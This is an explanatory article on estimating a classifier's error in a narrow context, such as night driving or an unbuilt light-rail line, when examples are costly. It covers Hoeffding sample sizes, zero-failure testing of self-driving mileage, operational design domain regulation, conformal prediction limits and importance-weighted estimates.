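# Measuring a classifier's error in a restricted context when real examples are costly

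## What is a classifier's error in a restricted context?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might label a photograph of a street "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", or a photograph of a retina "disease" or "no disease". Developers usually measure its quality by the share of all test inputs that it labels wrongly. But the people who use the classifier often apply it to only some of those inputs, such as roads at night or the patients of one clinic. They need to know its error on those inputs, which can be far from the average.

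A classifier's error in a restricted context can be hard to measure. Examples from the context may be rare or dangerous to collect, and none exist if the context is a building that hasn't been built yet. Statisticians and engineers work around the shortage by reweighting data from elsewhere, pooling data from related groups, generating artificial examples, or running simulations and checking them against a few real trials. Each method replaces the error of interest with one that is easy to measure, so the error of interest needs an exact definition first.

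### Test error

The usual mathematical setting has two random variables, the input X and the label Y, which is the correct answer for that input. For simplicity, Y is either 0 or 1 here. A joint distribution P determines how often each input occurs and how probable each label is for that input. The labels need probabilities because the same input can have different labels on different occasions. For example, two patients may have indistinguishable retinal photographs even though only one has the disease.

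A classifier is then a function g that assigns 0 or 1 to every input, and its test error is

err = P(g(X) ≠ Y),

the probability that g is wrong on a new pair from P. Testers estimate it by running g on labelled examples that played no part in its training and counting the mistakes. The test error belongs to the classifier and the distribution together. If the inputs change, err can change too, though nobody has touched the program.

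### The error within a context

A context is the part of the input space on which the classifier will be used. A context predicate, written φ, is a yes-or-no condition on an input that picks the context out. For a street camera, φ(x) might be "the average brightness of picture x is below a certain level". The conditional test error is the probability of a mistake on an input from the context:

err_φ = P(g(X) ≠ Y | φ(X)),

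where the vertical bar means "given that". In terms of counting, a tester throws away every example outside the context and takes the share of mistakes among the rest.

The overall error is a weighted average of the error inside the context and the error outside it:

err = P(φ)·err_φ + (1 − P(φ))·err_not-φ.

Here P(φ) is the share of all inputs that fall in the context. The second term cannot be negative, so P(φ)·err_φ is at most err, and dividing by P(φ) gives a ceiling:

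err_φ ≤ err / P(φ).

This ceiling is useful for large contexts. If a classifier errs on 2% of all inputs, its error is at most 4% in a context that contains half of them and at most 20% in a context that contains a tenth. If the context contains 2% of inputs or fewer, the ceiling is at least 100% and gives no information.

If a classifier's overall error is 2% and a context contains 1% of the inputs, its error in that context, err_φ, may be anything from 0 to 100%. Among 10,000 test inputs, the classifier makes 200 mistakes, and 100 of the inputs lie in the context. If it gets all 100 right, its error elsewhere is 200 in 9,900, or about 2.02%. If it gets all 100 wrong, its error elsewhere is 100 in 9,900, or about 1.01%. Halving the overall error to 1% leaves the range of err_φ unchanged. The overall error would have to fall to 0.1% to bring the maximum err_φ down to 10%.

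### A context that nobody can sample

The obvious way to measure a classifier's error in a context is to collect examples from that context and count the mistakes. Mukhopadhyay, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Context-Aware Design of Cyber-Physical Human Systems (CPHS)*, consider a case where this is impossible. The head of Louisiana's transport department must decide whether to spend more than a hundred million dollars on a light-rail line in New Orleans between the French Quarter and the Garden District. The money is well spent only if enough people ride and the average journey gets shorter. Predicting whether a particular resident would ride is a classification problem, where the input describes the resident and the label is 1 for a rider. But the line has not been built, so there are no riders to observe, and even a basic trial version would cost millions. Norfolk and Philadelphia have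 comparable systems, but ridership depends on who the travellers are and how they live, and New Orleans may differ from both cities.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the missing observations "future data" because they become available only after something has been built. An energy-efficient building raises the same problem, because its energy consumption depends on what the occupants do. A city's evacuation plan does too, because collecting the data would require a disaster.

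They compare this problem with the two that machine learning normally deals with. In one, the joint distribution of inputs and labels is known. Let η(x) be the probability that the label is 1 given input x. The best possible classifier answers 1 wherever η(x) is above one half and 0 elsewhere. Where η(x) is 0.7, for example, it answers 1 and is wrong 30% of the time. The error of any classifier g can be calculated without a test by averaging its probability of being wrong over all inputs, which is 1 − η(x) where g answers 1 and η(x) where it answers 0. For a context, the average covers only the inputs that satisfy φ. Because the best classifier is optimal for each input, it is also optimal within every context that φ can pick out. A specialised classifier is worth having only because real developers do not know η and have to learn from limited data with a limited range of models.

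In the other familiar case, the distribution is unknown but samples are easy to draw. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees that the share of mistakes in a large sample is very likely close to the true error. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues apply it to the training data, which is not quite justified, because the inequality holds for a classifier fixed before the sample is drawn. When a classifier is fitted to its training data, its error on that data is usually lower than its true error.

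The light-rail line fits neither case, because the distribution is unknown and nobody can sample it. The paper sketches two ideas for this situation. One is to assume that some other distributions, which people can sample, lie within a distance α of the real one, and to use them to construct an approximation to it. The quality of the approximation is measured by the largest gap, across a set of functions, between a function's average under the approximation and its average under the real distribution. In the simplest version, the only function is the identity, so the comparison is between two means. This is a weak standard, since distributions with equal means can differ in almost everything else, including how often a given classifier errs. The set-up also takes α as given, even though it is the distance to a distribution that nobody can observe.

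Their other idea matters most for measuring error. Let φ pick out the potential users of the New Orleans line. If examples that satisfy φ are hard to get, they suggest replacing φ with a predicate φ' whose examples are easy to get, perhaps by creating φ' in a virtual environment. A volunteer in a headset could choose between a bus and a train that nobody has built, and the experimenters could record the choice. Their own trial of the approach concerned light switches in a virtual office. The context that φ' describes is a substitute context, and the classifier's error there, err_φ', stands in for err_φ.

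Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give the proposal only a few lines in their paper. They pose the problem as finding the classifier with the smallest err_φ, and they do not say how to choose φ' or how to test whether a given φ' is close enough. Measuring the error of one finished classifier is in one respect a smaller task, because err_φ' has to agree with err_φ only for that classifier. Picking the best of many classifiers by their results in the substitute context requires err_φ' to track err_φ across all the candidates.

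The notation also doesn't distinguish between a predicate, which selects from the inputs that P already produces, and a headset experiment, which creates new ones. Calling both "contexts" is harmless as long as nobody infers that the simulated inputs are a subset of the real ones and come with real labels.

### Facts missing from the input

The definition of err_φ treats the context as a condition on the input. When that is accurate, restricting attention to the context changes how often each input occurs but not the probability of each label given the input, because x determines whether φ(x) holds. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift.

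Many contexts that people care about are not conditions on the input. Suppose the light-rail classifier receives a traveller's age, income and distance to work, but not the city, and that among people with one profile, 30% ride in Norfolk and 70% would ride in New Orleans. A classifier trained on Norfolk data will predict "will not ride" for that profile, which will be wrong 30% of the time in Norfolk and 70% in New Orleans. The best prediction for New Orleans is "will ride", so the rule that was optimal in every context no longer is. Selecting or reweighting the Norfolk records by age, income and distance could not reveal this, because the cities differ in how often people with the same profile ride.

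Adding the missing fact to the input makes the context a proper condition on x again. This solves the problem of definition, but not always the practical one. A column for the city is of little use if every labelled example comes from Norfolk. Recording the reasons cities differ, such as car ownership or the price of parking, is more promising because some people in Norfolk will share the circumstances of people in New Orleans. This works to the extent that the recorded reasons are the right ones.

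### How often each input will occur

A predicate determines which inputs count, but not how often each occurs. Suppose the predicate is "night", and two companies use the same pedestrian detector, which at night misses 1% of pedestrians on lit streets and 20% on unlit roads. For a taxi fleet that meets 90% of its night-time pedestrians on lit streets, the miss rate at night is 2.9%. For a rural delivery service that meets half of its night-time pedestrians there, it is 10.5%.

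The formula for err_φ uses frequencies from P, the distribution behind the existing data. That is right only if future use will resemble past use within the context. For the light-rail line, no existing record satisfies φ and P(φ) is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. Somebody has to state separately who the future riders will be and in what proportions.

*Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, by O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues, defines a classifier's expected error in a new place using how often each condition occurs there. It divides conditions into many small contexts c and describes the place by the probability p(c) of meeting each one. The expected error is the sum, over all contexts, of p(c) times the error within c. Labelled examples from the new place are unnecessary if the frequency of each condition there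 is known, for example from a weather service's records of how often it snows in Boston.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this on an existing object detector, counting only the pedestrians it missed and ignoring false alarms. The test data were 10,000 images from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of road scenes from across the United States. They searched the available descriptors and selected three: image brightness, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and the type of scene. Dividing brightness into ten bands gave 60 contexts, and for any context without test examples they assumed that the detector would miss every pedestrian. For new mixtures of conditions within the same collection, the predicted miss rates were off by 0.5% to 2% for pedestrians outside the road and by 2% to 5% for those in it, who are in more danger. For two separate collections, the bias was 10% or less.

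The method assumes that the error within each small context is the same in the test and in use, so missing facts are again a problem. If another city or camera makes pedestrians harder to detect at the same brightness and in the same kind of scene, the prediction is wrong however accurate the frequencies are. The weaker results on the separate collections are consistent with this. Describing the contexts in more detail makes the assumption safer, but the number of contexts multiplies with every added descriptor, and soon most of them contain no test examples. In this study, three descriptors were the best compromise.

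### Contexts in regulation

Engineers of automated vehicles have the most developed practice of writing down contexts, which they call operational design domains (ODDs). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, including limits of environment, geography and time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. This ODD can be written as a context predicate φ that holds when all three conditions hold.

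ISO 34503 is the current international standard for specifying an operational design domain (ODD), and is still in its first edition, from August 2023 (ISO, 2023). It applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. It sorts these conditions into scenery (fixed features such as junctions and road surfaces), environment (weather, airborne particles, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Testers can then decide whether a test scenario lies inside the ODD, outside it or at its boundary.

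ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions that a vehicle may meet where it will be deployed. A vehicle designed for dry roads may go into service in a city where it snows. The context for measuring its error is the overlap of the two domains if it reliably stops or hands over control when snow begins; otherwise, the context also includes snow. ISO defines both domains as sets of conditions, without frequencies, so a city with forty hours of rain a year and one with four hundred can fall under the same description.

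The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds detailed rules for a particularly narrow context, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and in normal operation it may switch the feature on or off only in a parking space or a designated handover area, after checking the conditions against the ODD. If the car appears to leave its ODD only because its positioning was briefly inaccurate, it may continue once it has confirmed its location. Even when a context has painted boundaries, a vehicle's sensors can indicate the wrong context.

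*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the EU approval rules, which require evidence that an automated vehicle does not raise the overall level of risk compared with manually driven vehicles, and separate evidence that it does not raise the risk in each safety-relevant scenario. A good reason for the second requirement is that overall risk can stay low even when risk is high in a rare scenario, as the 1% context shows.

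In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a draft UN technical regulation, manufacturers would have to describe an ODD's geographic limits, roads and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A draft UN Regulation on the approval of automated driving systems, provisionally No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to its governing treaty object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

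In medicine the corresponding text is a device's intended population. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, for adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes but had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. The clinic has to establish these facts from the patient's records because the photograph does not include them. An earlier diagnosis also changes the label probabilities, because if two patients have equally ambiguous photographs, the one with the diagnosis is more likely to have the eye disease. The wording does not specify the mix of patients. A clinic where most patients have had diabetes for twenty years and a clinic where most learned of it last month both serve the intended population, but the program's error may well differ between them.

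## How many examples from the context are needed, and why are they costly?

A tester can estimate err_φ as the share of random examples from the context that the classifier gets wrong. The number of examples needed depends on how close this share must be to the true error and how much risk of a misleading sample the tester will accept.

### The basic sample size

Call the number of examples n, the acceptable margin ε and the acceptable risk of missing that margin δ. If the examples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a miss:

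P(|observed share of mistakes − err_φ| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, so n is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 examples. Raising the confidence to 99% increases n only to 1,060. Narrowing the margin to 1 point at 95% confidence increases n to 18,445, because the formula divides by ε². The size of the context does not appear in the formula, so a random sample of 738 patients gives the same margin and confidence for a country as for a town.

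The size of the context does, however, greatly affect how many inputs a tester must draw to find the examples. If the tester can only draw from all inputs and discard those outside the context, collecting n examples takes about n/P(φ) draws. For a context that contains 0.1% of inputs, collecting 738 examples takes about 738,000 draws. If a program can check φ first, as it can with the brightness of a picture, only those 738 examples need labels. If an expert has to judge whether each input belongs to the context, the expert must examine all 738,000.

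Mukhopadhyay and colleagues apply the inequality to the training error, which it does not cover. Their method chooses, from all possible functions, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. That function could be a lookup table that stores the label of every training input and outputs 0 for every other input. Its training error is zero unless the same input occurs with two different labels, but its true error could be almost anything.

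Relying on the training error requires a stronger argument that covers every candidate at once. With M candidates, the chance that at least one has a measured error outside the margin is at most M times the chance for a single candidate, so the 2 in the formula becomes 2M. For a thousand candidates, n rises from 738 to 2,120. If the candidates include all functions on an infinite set of inputs, no sample is large enough. Testers face the same problem if they keep reusing one set of 738 examples to choose between versions of a classifier, which is tempting when examples from the context are scarce.

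### Tests without a single mistake

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, an error near 50%, so it requires more examples than necessary when mistakes are rare. A classifier with error p gets n examples in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is at most 5% and the classifier makes no mistakes, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the error is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p. Showing that the error is below 1% therefore takes about 300 examples with no mistakes. A perfect score on 738 examples shows that the error is below about 0.4%, while the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives a bound of 4.5%.

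Each mistake on the test increases the number of examples needed. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, restates the exact rule for a test with k mistakes. The upper limit on the error is the largest p at which making k or fewer mistakes has probability at least δ. At 95% confidence, an upper limit of p requires about 3/p examples with no mistakes, about 4.7/p with one, and about 6.3/p with two.

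*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars by treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

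These calculations assume that nothing is known about the car beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher objects that nobody would build a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives anywhere. The researcher and colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

The difference can be large. Suppose engineering evidence makes it 90% likely that a car's death rate is a tenth of the rate for human drivers, and 10% likely that the two are equal. Driving about 76 million miles without a death would raise the 90% to 95%. But this result depends on the initial 90%, which is hard to justify in an unfamiliar context.

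### What driverless mileage can establish

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports growth of 50 million miles a quarter, which would bring the total to roughly 350 million by early December. Waymo alone has therefore driven further than RAND's 275 million miles.

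The 271.3 million miles are more than enough to compare injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over that distance than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Deaths alone are harder to compare. At RAND's human rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, and a driver no better than a human would have a 5% chance of causing none. At 350 million miles that chance is about 2%, but the chance of at most one death is about 11%, so a single death would leave the comparison undecided. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, saying it has too few miles.

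Waymo also combines miles driven by successive versions of its software, so the record covers several systems. Splitting it by version would meet the requirement of a fixed system, but would leave less data on each version.

Narrower contexts have far fewer miles to measure. In the Atlanta area, Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, a 100% reduction from the human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles. At that benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo would need nearly 14 million miles in Atlanta without such a crash to show that its rate is below the benchmark. The published comparison covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, so it gives no direct evidence about driving in snow, and adding more miles in Phoenix would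 not change that.

An average can hide poor performance in one context. In an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But in Austin, one of the four cities, the cars crashed more often than people did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Both results can be right, since the institute counted all police-reportable crashes and its data ended in 2024.

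The injury risk of a mile also depends on whether the car is carrying anyone. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so its injury rate is lower even if it drives no better. Waymo responds that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

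### Reweighting cannot avoid the cost of filtering

A tester with plenty of data from outside the context might hope to use it by weighting it instead of discarding it. This is importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by drawing inputs from another and multiplying each result by an importance weight. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives the number of draws needed.

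Let ρ(x) be the importance weight of input x, meaning its probability in the context divided by its probability in the data at hand. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D measures how far the two distributions differ, and equals the average of ln ρ(x) over inputs from the context. The theorem is that about exp(D) draws from the data at hand are necessary and sufficient, as long as ln ρ(x) stays close to its average for most inputs from the context. The expected error of the estimate is small with many times exp(D) draws, but with far fewer than exp(D) the method usually fails even to estimate the average of the constant 1.

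For a context that a yes-or-no predicate picks out, the calculation is short. Inputs outside the context have weight 0, and every input inside has weight 1/P(φ), because restricting the distribution to the context scales up all the probabilities there by the same factor. So ln ρ(x) is ln(1/P(φ)) for every input in the context, its average D is the same number, and

exp(D) = 1/P(φ).

If a tester makes far fewer random draws than the average number needed to find one example from the context, the sample will probably contain none, and there will be nothing to weight. Because the examples inside the context have equal weights, dividing the weighted mistakes by the total weight gives the share of those examples that the classifier gets wrong. Importance sampling is then the same procedure as filtering.

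The theorem gives the scale of the problem but is a poor guide to the exact sample size. For a hard predicate, its upper bound guarantees an average error of at most 5 points only after 160,000/P(φ) draws, while Hoeffding's inequality gives its own 5-point guarantee after 738/P(φ). Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to make their bounds tight.

A tester can find relevant examples with fewer draws by changing where the draws come from. Recording only after sunset, for example, yields a far higher share of night scenes than recording all day. Accelerated driving simulation similarly produces dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then corrects for this with weights.

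### Why examples are costly

Examples can be costly for several reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless for another. If a context is merely rare, such as snow in a mild city, examples of it still appear in the ordinary stream of inputs. The tester can record the stream cheaply, filter it, and pay to label only what remains. Alternatively, the tester can collect examples in a place where snow is common, but this works only if the input contains the facts that make the two places differ.

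Danger is another obstacle, because producing more examples puts people at risk. A classifier that only labels pictures can be tested safely on recordings of past accidents, since its answers no longer affect anyone. A system that steers a vehicle can't be tested this way, because a different decision would have changed what happened next. It needs a simulator, or a closed track with dummies in place of pedestrians. Recordings may not even exist for the city evacuation plan of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues.

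Filtering and reweighting both fail when the context does not exist yet. The Chatterjee–Diaconis theorem assumes that anything that can happen in the context can also happen in the data at hand. For the unbuilt New Orleans line, P(φ) is zero, so 1/P(φ) is infinite. The tester has to use a substitute context and argue that it is close enough. A small trial, if affordable, supplies a few real examples to check that argument.

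A hospital may hold thousands of labelled scans that it cannot release for privacy reasons. The formulas above need only the number of examples and the number of mistakes, so the developer can send the classifier to the hospital and ask for those counts. If the hospital cannot run outside software, it might release artificial records modelled on the real ones, but it would be unclear how closely they match.

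Labels can be the main expense even when inputs are plentiful, for example when three specialists have to agree on every scan. The tester can have the specialists label a well-chosen sample, or use a cheaper source of labels for most scans and have the specialists correct its labels on a few.

### Guarantees for very small contexts

All the calculations so far concern one context that the tester has named in advance. A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, and a regulator might want one for every small group at once. Such guarantees are mostly impossible to obtain without assumptions about the distribution.

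The best-known results concern conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. It uses held-out examples to decide how large the set must be to include the correct label with, say, 95% probability, and it works for any distribution. But the 95% is an average over all inputs. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, so the 5% average error rate describes neither group. He proposes choosing the categories beforehand and calibrating each one on its own examples, so that the 95% holds within each category.

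The remedy fails for single inputs. Vovk proved that if each exact input has probability zero, as with continuous measurements, a method that guarantees 95% coverage at essentially every input must include each possible label at least 95% of the time, even a label that is plainly wrong. With two labels, its sets contain at least 1.9 labels on average, so they are nearly useless. This happens because the data almost never contain the exact input. Two data distributions that differ only in a tiny region around that input produce practically the same data, and the method must reach 95% coverage under both.

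The same reasoning applies to err_φ. If one input in n belongs to the context, a random sample of n inputs has about a 37% chance of including none from the context, and a sample with none gives no evidence about whether err_φ is 0 or 100%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The ceiling err/P(φ) gives a crude way to achieve this, because a method with 99.5% coverage overall fails on at most 5% of any group of that size. For predictions of a continuous quantity, they proved that no method can do essentially better, so the predicted ranges must be very wide. Requiring coverage in every group is too demanding, because it includes oddly shaped groups that nobody would think to define.

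Guarantees become possible again when the list of groups is limited. Barber and colleagues measure a list's richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. Useful guarantees exist if the VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples in the smallest group. If it exceeds about twice the total number of examples, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is no better than the crude solution. For groups of the form "everything within a certain distance of this input", the VC dimension is one more than the number of measurements per input. For photographs with a million brightness values, the stronger form is therefore no better than the crude solution if the tester has fewer than about half a million examples.

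Testing a short list of contexts is feasible but can still take many examples. A tester would need 1,557 examples from each of the 60 road contexts of O'Brien and colleagues to measure the error in each to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all 60 results together. That is about 93,000 examples in total, while their test collection had 10,000 images.

Similar limits hold for estimating an average at a single input, according to the review of earlier work in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025). A classifier's error at one input is such an average, of a variable that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Estimating it requires an assumption that connects the input to others, for example that label probabilities change smoothly between similar patients. With enough data, methods based on that assumption can approach the right coverage for each individual,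 but a sample with no examples near a given patient cannot confirm that the assumption holds there.

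## Can labelled data from elsewhere be reweighted to stand in for the context?

A tester with few labelled examples from the context often has many from another collection, the source, which might come from another city, another hospital or an earlier year. If the source contains the same kinds of input as the context but in different proportions, the tester can weight each example to correct the proportions. Under one assumption about the labels, the weighted share of mistakes is an unbiased estimate of err_φ.

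### The weighted estimate

The assumption is that the source and the context differ only by covariate shift, so each input has the same label probabilities in both. The term goes back to a paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. Let q(x) be the probability of input x in the source and p(x) its probability in the context. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier g is wrong on x. This depends only on g and on the label probabilities at x, so under covariate shift it is the same in both places. Then

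err_φ = Σ p(x)·e(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·e(x).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight ρ(x). The right-hand side is an average over the source, so the tester can estimate it from n labelled source examples:

estimate = (1/n)·Σ ρ(xᵢ)·mᵢ,

where mᵢ is 1 if g gets example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The only other requirement is that every input that can occur in the context can also occur in the source.

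If the context is the part of the source that satisfies φ, weighting is the same as filtering, as the previous section showed. Weighting improves on filtering when the source covers the whole context but in the wrong proportions.

Suppose a company has tested a pedestrian detector on 1,000 pictures, 900 taken by day and 100 at night. It wants to use the detector in delivery vans, whose cameras will take 30% of their pictures by day and 70% at night. In the test, the detector was wrong on 18 day pictures (2%) and 12 night pictures (12%), an overall error of 3%. Each day picture gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, and each night picture gets a weight of 0.7/0.1, or 7. The weighted estimate is (18 × 1/3 + 12 × 7)/1,000, which is 9%. This is the right answer for the vans, because 30% of 2% plus 70% of 12% is also 9%.

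### What weighted examples are worth

The weighted estimate is less precise than you would expect from 1,000 examples. Twelve night pictures account for 84 of the 90 weighted mistakes, and one more mistake on a night picture would raise the estimate by 0.7 percentage points.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, measure this loss with the average squared weight over the source, written d₂. The average weight is always 1, so d₂ is 1 when the source matches the context and grows as they diverge. Dividing the number of source examples, n, by d₂ gives the effective sample size. For the vans, d₂ = 0.9 × (1/3)² + 0.1 × 7² = 5, so the 1,000 pictures are equivalent to about 200 from the context. If half the source pictures had been taken at night, the weights would be 0.6 and 1.4, d₂ would be 1.16, and the 1,000 pictures would be equivalent to about 862.

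The effective sample size is a rule of thumb, because it ignores which examples the detector gets wrong. The detector makes most of its mistakes on night examples, which have the largest weights. The standard error of the estimate is therefore 2.4 points, about what 140 examples from the context would give.

Testers often calculate the effective sample size from the weights in their sample, as (Σρ)²/Σρ². The result can be badly misleading when the source contains few examples from part of the context. A sample of 20 pictures from the company's source has a 12% chance of containing no night pictures. Its weights would then all be equal, and the formula would give its maximum value, 20, even though the sample has no information about the night pictures that make up 70% of the context.

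### Using weights to choose a classifier

Developers often estimate error by cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, train on all but one, count mistakes on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each mistake by the example's importance weight. They proved that if the developer leaves out one of the n examples at a time, the average result equals the error expected in the context from a classifier trained on n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any classifier and any way of scoring mistakes, provided that the weights are correct.

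The first test of the method was an artificial problem with two input measurements and 500 training examples. Cross-validation determined whether the classifier used the importance weights fully, partly or not at all during training. Over 1,000 runs, weighted cross-validation led to an average test error of 10.8%, compared with 13.2% for ordinary cross-validation. Choosing by the true test error would have given 9.0%.

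Their real data came from brain-computer interfaces, in which electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity and a classifier works out, for example, which hand a person is preparing to move. These signals change between sessions. For 14 data sets from five people, they trained on 280 labelled recordings from one session, estimated the weights using unlabelled recordings from the first half of a later session, and tested on the second half.

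Compared with an unweighted classifier, the weighted procedure lowered the error in five data sets, raised it in one and made no difference in eight. The largest improvement was from 22.5% to 17.5%, on only 30 test recordings. Weighted training with ordinary cross-validation also reached 17.5%, so the improvement came from weighted training, not weighted validation. Weighted validation beat ordinary validation in three data sets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and was never worse. In the data set with the largest measured shift, weighted validation selected no weighting, although partial weighting would have reduced the error from 21.3% to 20.0%.

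The brain-computer experiment shows that reweighting helps modestly in choosing a classifier. It is weaker evidence that reweighting measures err_φ accurately, because an estimate can rank classifiers correctly and still be several points too low for all of them.

### When a few examples decide the result

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if it varies too much from sample to sample. If no weight exceeds M, Hoeffding's inequality applies with a margin M times as wide. For the delivery vans, M is 7, and the guaranteed margin at 95% confidence is 30 percentage points. Cortes and colleagues proved a sharper limit that depends mainly on d₂. With 95% confidence, the true error exceeds the estimate by no more than

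2M·ln(20)/(3n) + √(2·d₂·ln(20)/n),

which is about 19 points for the vans. Both guarantees are far wider than the standard error of 2.4 points suggests is necessary, because they have to hold wherever the mistakes fall.

Many realistic weights have no maximum. Cosma Shalizi's blog post *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with the same spread and means only 0.05 standard deviations apart. The curves are almost identical, but the ratio between them grows without limit far out in one tail. This does little harm, because such extreme inputs hardly ever occur. When the means of two such curves differ by s standard deviations, d₂ is exp(s²), so 1,000 examples are still worth 997 at s = 0.05, but only 18 at s = 2 and less than one at s = 3.

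Small shifts add up when an input has many measurements. If a hundred independent measurements each shift by 0.3 standard deviations, d₂ is exp(100 × 0.09), or about 8,100, and 1,000 source examples are again worth less than one example from the context.

A difference in spread can be worse than a difference in means. For bell curves, d₂ is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the context's. Cortes and colleagues trained classifiers with importance weights on artificial data on both sides of this limit. At a ratio of 0.75, the error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew. At 0.3, it was still close to 50%, no better than guessing, after 5,000 examples.

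They also describe a source with a standard deviation of 1 and a context with a standard deviation of 10, both centred on zero. The source covers only the middle of the context, so the few source examples far from the centre have to represent most of it. The largest weight in the sample grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so a handful of examples dominate the result however many the tester collects.

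Practitioners commonly cap the largest weights. This reduces the variance but biases the estimate, because it gives too little influence to inputs that the source under-represents. In Cortes and colleagues' experiment, capping changed nothing until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Grouping examples with similar weights and giving each group its average weight worked better. Practitioners also commonly divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, so that no example can count for more than 100% of the total. The resulting estimate is slightly biased in small samples, and a single example can still dominate it.

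### Estimating the weights

The van company knew its weights because it knew how often the vans would drive at night. For most inputs, nobody knows p(x) or q(x), so the tester must estimate their ratio from labelled examples from the source and unlabelled inputs from the context.

*Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) estimates the ratio of the two distributions directly. It calls estimating each distribution and then dividing a naive approach. Dividing is risky because a small error in q(x) becomes a large error in the ratio wherever q(x) is close to zero. Estimating both distributions is also more work than the tester needs to do.

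A popular direct method trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from context inputs. The tester mixes equal numbers of each and fits a model of the probability c(x) that input x came from the context. The importance weight is then c(x)/(1 − c(x)). In the van example, the probability that a night picture in this mixture came from the context is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875. Dividing 0.875 by 0.125 gives 7, the correct weight.

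This second classifier may rely on differences that have nothing to do with the labels. If the vans' cameras print a small logo in the corner of every picture, the classifier can use the logo to tell the two collections apart perfectly. The estimated weights of the source pictures would then be close to zero, even though the logo does not make pedestrians harder to detect.

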